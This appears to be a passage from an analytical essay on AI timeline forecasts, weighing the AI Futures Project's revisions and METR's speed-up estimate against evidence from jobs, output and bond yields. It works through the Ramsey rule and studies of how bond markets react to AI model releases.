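The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. For uplift per index point, the July date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, and the December date comes from accepting the staff's own reports as accurate.

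Taking the methods together, every author thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

The earliest date, February 2027, is the least plausible. To get it, the modellers kept only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even under Kokotajlo's August inputs, the group's most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4%. The date therefore comes from unusual simulations in which AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When the modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 between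 May and November is slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

A result to which a model gave less than 4% is evidence against the model, the measurement or both. Suppose someone trusted the 4%, and thinks that METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the speed-up were really that large and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it really is that large is then:

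(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Someone who trusts METR much more than this can reasonably believe the 1.7 figure, but then has less reason to rely on the same model's prediction for February. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in both its inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. Their overall forecast is only for some time in 2027, so they evidently don't fully trust the February date either.

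The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's range for the whole acceleration is a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is a guess, its part is a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought that METR's report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi took the argument seriously but did not go as far as the group, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also argued that people should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace all along. If he is right, the size of the November revision partly reflects how little weight the group had given to the companies' statements.

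### What the revisions show

Large revisions do not by themselves discredit a forecaster. Someone who knows which way the next revision will go should make it now, so good forecasts move in both directions. But there is a limit to how often they should move far. If a consistent forecaster gives an event a probability p, the chance that they will ever raise it to q or more is at most p/q. Someone who gave SAR in 2027 a 15% chance should expect to reach 50% no more than 30% of the time (0.15/0.5). One jump of that size is unremarkable, but several in a few years would suggest the forecaster had been too confident each time.

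The December revision is more troubling than the one in November, when the group was reacting to a surprising measurement. In December, changing the equations moved the date by three to five years, mostly without new facts about AI. Until the equations stabilize, a forecast needs a range at least that wide just to account for them, before adding uncertainty about growth rates.

Lifland's ranges were wide enough to allow for this. His April and August medians both fell well inside the range he had given in December. But people mostly repeat the medians. A fair summary of his August forecast for automated coding was "between 2027 and 2070, most likely in the early part", and someone who remembered it that way would have seen much less of a reversal in November.

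His corrections for the model's unknown errors have a mixed record. When *AI 2027* came out, he chose 2030 instead of the model's December 2028, and in December 2025 he was glad he had. He then moved the new model's date later too, but by November he thought even the unadjusted date had been too late.

Other forecasters changed direction over the same period. In summer 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely, because progress that year had been only somewhat faster than usual. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then expected 2026 to be a decent amount faster than 2025. It also admitted underestimating how much longer AI's time horizon is on programming tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. The expected ratio had been about 4 times,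 but it seemed to be about 20 times. The AI Futures Project's reversals were therefore not just a product of its own model, because the evidence also changed direction.

### How many independent forecasts there are

Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models are independent methods, so the evidence is stronger when all of them move towards earlier dates. The methods are only partly independent. The thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered before *AI 2027* existed, so they can't have been copying it. But forecasters on Metaculus can read the modellers' updates, and nearly everyone now looks at the same METR charts.

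The November methods overlap much more. The filtered model relies directly on METR's estimate, which is based on data from Anthropic. The other extrapolations rely largely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, automation index and staff surveys. The six methods in the table may therefore reflect little more than one company's experience as interpreted by one small group.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates have errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average is:

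σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If six methods are each typically wrong by 12 months and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error to about 5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess but seems plausible here, the typical error of the average is still 11 months, and the six methods are worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. Their agreement on 2027 therefore adds very little to the confidence that METR's report deserves on its own.

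The same caution applies to the people who changed their forecasts after reading that report. Mother Jones calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm in the AI safety community, which it describes as a small world. Ten experts who move their dates after reading one document are each giving an opinion about how much it matters, not a new measurement of AI progress.

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models as rigorously as they test climate models, by challenging the core assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes. titotal did some of this unprompted. The group has also graded itself more openly than most forecasters, but an outsider can't properly check a forecast that depends on redacted figures. Similar records from OpenAI or Google would help more than another way of extending Anthropic's trend.

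Of the inputs the group has used, revenue is the furthest removed from test scores and researchers' impressions, because it depends on what customers will pay. But the August model still relied on a guess about how much a leading company would be earning when it reached Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo supplied that guess along with the others.

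## Evidence from the economy and financial markets

AI companies' revenue is growing several-fold a year, but the rest of the American economy looked fairly ordinary at the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and economic growth was good but not extraordinary. Inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates were close to their highest in more than twenty years. One economic theory predicts high rates if investors expect AI to transform the economy, though this rise probably has other causes.

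### Revenue, output and jobs

Customers evidently find AI models very useful, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. But that is only about 0.1% of world output. If that share quadrupled every year, it would be 0.4% after one year, 1.6% after two and 6.4% after three, so someone watching only the size of the world economy might notice nothing unusual until the third year.

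American output is growing well. Financial Express' *US 30-year Treasury yield hits 5.44%, highest since 2004* (2026) puts second-quarter growth at around 8%, including inflation. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What higher bond yields mean for investors* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimate of 3.6% for the third quarter after inflation, about as fast as the economy grew in the late 1990s. Some of the growth comes from building data centres, which adds to output before anyone has used the AI inside them. Productivity would be a better sign that AI is changing how people work, but The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, finds that excitement about productivity still rests more on expectations than on hard data.

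Evidence from the job market is more mixed. American unemployment was low in November, but payrolls shrank by 6,000 out of about 160 million jobs. Such a small change in a single month is weak evidence about AI either way. The unemployment rate can miss some of the harm to workers, because it does not count people who have given up looking for work or graduates who settle for a worse job. But if AI were already automating most work, unemployment would hardly be this low.

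### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the economy will go on looking like this for a long time. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, through the same slow processes as other general-purpose technologies, and that people can stay in control of it. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

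They argue that methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. Methods, such as a better language model, can improve within months. Applications take longer because someone has to turn a model into a product that works reliably in a hospital or a law firm. Adoption is slowest because organisations have to change their routines, retrain their staff and often wait for new rules, and these steps do not speed up in proportion to a model's capabilities.

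Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After a few such failures, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool for longer. Counts of users can exaggerate adoption. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

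The three speeds resemble Sarma and colleagues' distinction between capability, deployment and social transformation. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that the later stages will take decades however fast the first stage goes. The growth in AI revenue is some evidence against this. Programmers, at least, have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But software is unusually easy to change and test, so programming may be a poor guide to how quickly medicine or construction will adopt AI.

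The main reply is that AI research needs almost no adoption outside the AI companies. A company can give its newest model to its own researchers the day training finishes, without needing a licence or a customer. The researchers already know how to use it and can redesign their work around it within weeks. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, which national statistics don't reflect. If an intelligence explosion is possible, it could start before most firms have adopted AI.

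Economic data should therefore be calm for now under either view. Suppose data like those of 2026 had a 98% chance of occurring if the normal-technology view is right, and a 90% chance if AI is about to automate its own research. The data should then raise the odds in favour of the normal-technology view by only about 9%.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that automated research would mostly produce better methods, leaving applications and adoption as slow as before. That seems right for hospitals but is less clear for work done entirely on a computer, because a firm might need to change little to use an AI that can learn a job from the same documents and messages as a new employee.

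### The interest-rate test

Output and employment data describe the recent past, whereas long-term bond prices depend on what investors expect to happen decades from now. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using these prices to test whether investors expect transformative AI.

People save partly because they might need the money more in the future than they do now. Someone who expects to be ten times richer or dead in a decade has little reason to save. If many people expected AI to cause either outcome, interest rates should rise, because people would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because an AI boom might raise them while the risk of extinction would lower them.

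The simplest version of the theory is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. ρ is time preference, or how much people prefer to have things sooner, and it rises if they think they may not survive. g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues take ρ as 1% and σ as 1. If people expect consumption to grow by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If people expect 30% growth, which is Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, the rate is 31%.

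No rich country has real interest rates near 31%. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, they concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

However, the 31% applies only if people are certain of the boom. A bond is most valuable in the futures where the boom fails to happen and its owner still needs the money, so those futures have a large effect on its price. Suppose people think that growth will either stay at 1% or jump to 30% after three years. With the same ρ and σ, these are the real interest rates that would follow:

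| Chance of the boom | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 22.3% | 28.1% |

Even if investors gave the boom a 50% chance, the 30-year rate would rise to only 4.3%. The 10-year rate is a much better test of a claim about the next few years.

On 23 November 2026 the real yield on American government bonds was 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. In this simple model, the 10-year yield corresponds to about a 9% chance of a boom starting within three years if the rate without AI would be 2%, and about 19% if it would be 1%. Nobody knows what that rate would be. Both estimates also attribute to AI the effect of everything else that has raised rates, so bond investors as a group probably either do not share Amodei's hunch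 that a "country of geniuses" is as likely as not within three years, or do not expect it to bring explosive growth.

The 30-year yield rules out much less. It is consistent with a 30% chance of a boom under the first baseline and a 48% chance under the second. Investors could therefore consider transformative AI this likely while the interest rate remained fairly ordinary, though these figures are not estimates of what they actually believe.

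In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Basil Halperin called the interest-rate test a simple gut check that rules out only extreme growth within a short time. Growth of 5% a year would be astounding, but he thought it would be hard to detect in interest rates, which had already risen about three percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably for other reasons. He considers a rapid acceleration in growth quite possible in the long run.

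Some data support the theory. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. Real interest rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and rose when those expectations rose. But these expectations differed by about a percentage point, and nobody has observed how people save when they expect 30% growth.

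### Why rates have risen

The 10-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026. At an auction on 19 November it reached 2.903%, the highest at a 10-year auction since July 2002, *US-Anleihen* reports. The test predicts a rise if investors are starting to expect transformative AI. But the yield was 4.41% in January 2000, when nobody was pricing in AGI, and there are many other explanations for the recent rise. Hargreaves Lansdown attributes it mostly to investors expecting the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise interest rates. Financial Express also mentions government debt and the higher energy prices that followed the war with Iran.

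AI could be raising interest rates in a less dramatic way, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) examines a week in early November when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks argues that long-term yields should also have fallen if AI borrowing had been holding them up, but yields hardly moved. He blames government deficits instead. One week is a small sample, and something else may have pushed yields up at the same time, hiding a fall.

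Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied a longer period. They examined the natural rate, the real interest rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed, which has risen by roughly one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They added up its changes over the three days around each important piece of news. The rate rose around news about government finances, but only enough to explain about a fifth of the increase, and it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around releases of major AI models. They regard the overall rise since 2020 as a puzzle.

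### How bonds react to new models

Two economists, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), expected investors' beliefs about AI to show up in bond prices, and were the first to document a fall in bond yields around AI model releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

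To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a p-value of about 0.04 using 15 trading days on either side of each release. With 30 days on either side, it was 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standards.

They then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The site's median forecast date for general AI moved earlier in the period around each of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, though more than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Neither the American stock market nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear reaction, which is also odd.

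The result is a problem for the interest-rate test, because news that AI is arriving sooner seems to lower rates instead of raising them. In the simplest economic model, each release reduced either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total about 1.5 points, leaving very little of the normal American growth rate. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic while spending so much on AI.

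Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders, while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. Or the gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra money. In either case, rates could fall even though investors expect faster growth.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by three finance researchers, raises another possibility, that faster growth would increase tax revenue, making government debt safer and borrowing cheaper. If that were the main reason, the cost of insuring against an American default should also have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of this kind.

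The effect on yields also seems to depend on the type of model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose after releases of open models, which anybody can download and run. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit the explanations based on who gets rich, but the data cannot yet confirm this.

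Andrews and Farboodi reasonably conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will have broad economic effects. If expecting transformative AI can lower interest rates, moderate rates are weaker evidence that investors think it is far off.

### Why markets could be silent or wrong

Interest rates might also stay low for reasons unrelated to who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of most of them, and extra money would matter less. But if it brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as they could to pay for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Envy could also break it if people care only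 about how much they have compared with others, because a boom that enriched everyone equally would leave them feeling no better off. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still push rates up.

Uncertainty pushes interest rates down, which is the opposite of growth's effect. Someone who thinks AI might either make them rich or end their career has a reason to save in case they lose their career. If enough people do this, expecting AI could lower rates even if the average person ends up much better off.

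Markets may also be wrong. Investors who expect transformative AI can bet on higher interest rates, but they make money only when other investors change their minds, and they may run out of funds before then. Their winnings would be of little or no use if AI made everyone rich or killed everyone. These bets are therefore less attractive than their expected profit suggests, so a well-informed minority may do little to correct prices. Bond investors also have no special knowledge of unreleased models. Still, they manage enormous sums and have strong reasons to notice a coming boom even a year or two before other people do, so it would be surprising if they ignored overwhelming evidence of one.

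### What AI companies buy

Amodei limited Anthropic's purchases of computing power, even though he expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years, because the revenue might come later. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought for the fastest case and was wrong by a single year, it could go bankrupt.

He could do this and still believe his own forecast, as an invented example shows. A company can buy either $200 billion of computing power, which it is sure to sell, or $600 billion. The extra $400 billion of computing power would bring in $600 billion if customers arrive in time and nothing if they don't. On average, the extra purchase makes money only if the chance of customers arriving in time is above two-thirds. A careful company would want better odds than that, because losing $400 billion would ruin it.

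Amodei gave roughly even odds for one to three years and expected revenue to come later still. Someone who sincerely held those beliefs would turn down the larger purchase, but so would someone who privately expected slower progress, so his caution is weak evidence for or against his sincerity. It does count against any suggestion that he was nearly certain of a particular year.

Anthropic has also invested boldly. Epoch AI traced debt behind its building programme that was more than five times the company's annual revenue at the time, so Anthropic must have expected revenue to grow very quickly, as it then did. But lenders and the chipmaker Broadcom took on part of the risk, and a company could make the same bet because it expected to sell many coding assistants, without believing that AI would soon outdo Nobel Prize winners.

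Amodei partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, since he held back because he expects a lag before even a data centre full of geniuses could earn trillions of dollars. He expects that lag to last years rather than the decades they predict, but he took it seriously enough to buy fewer chips.
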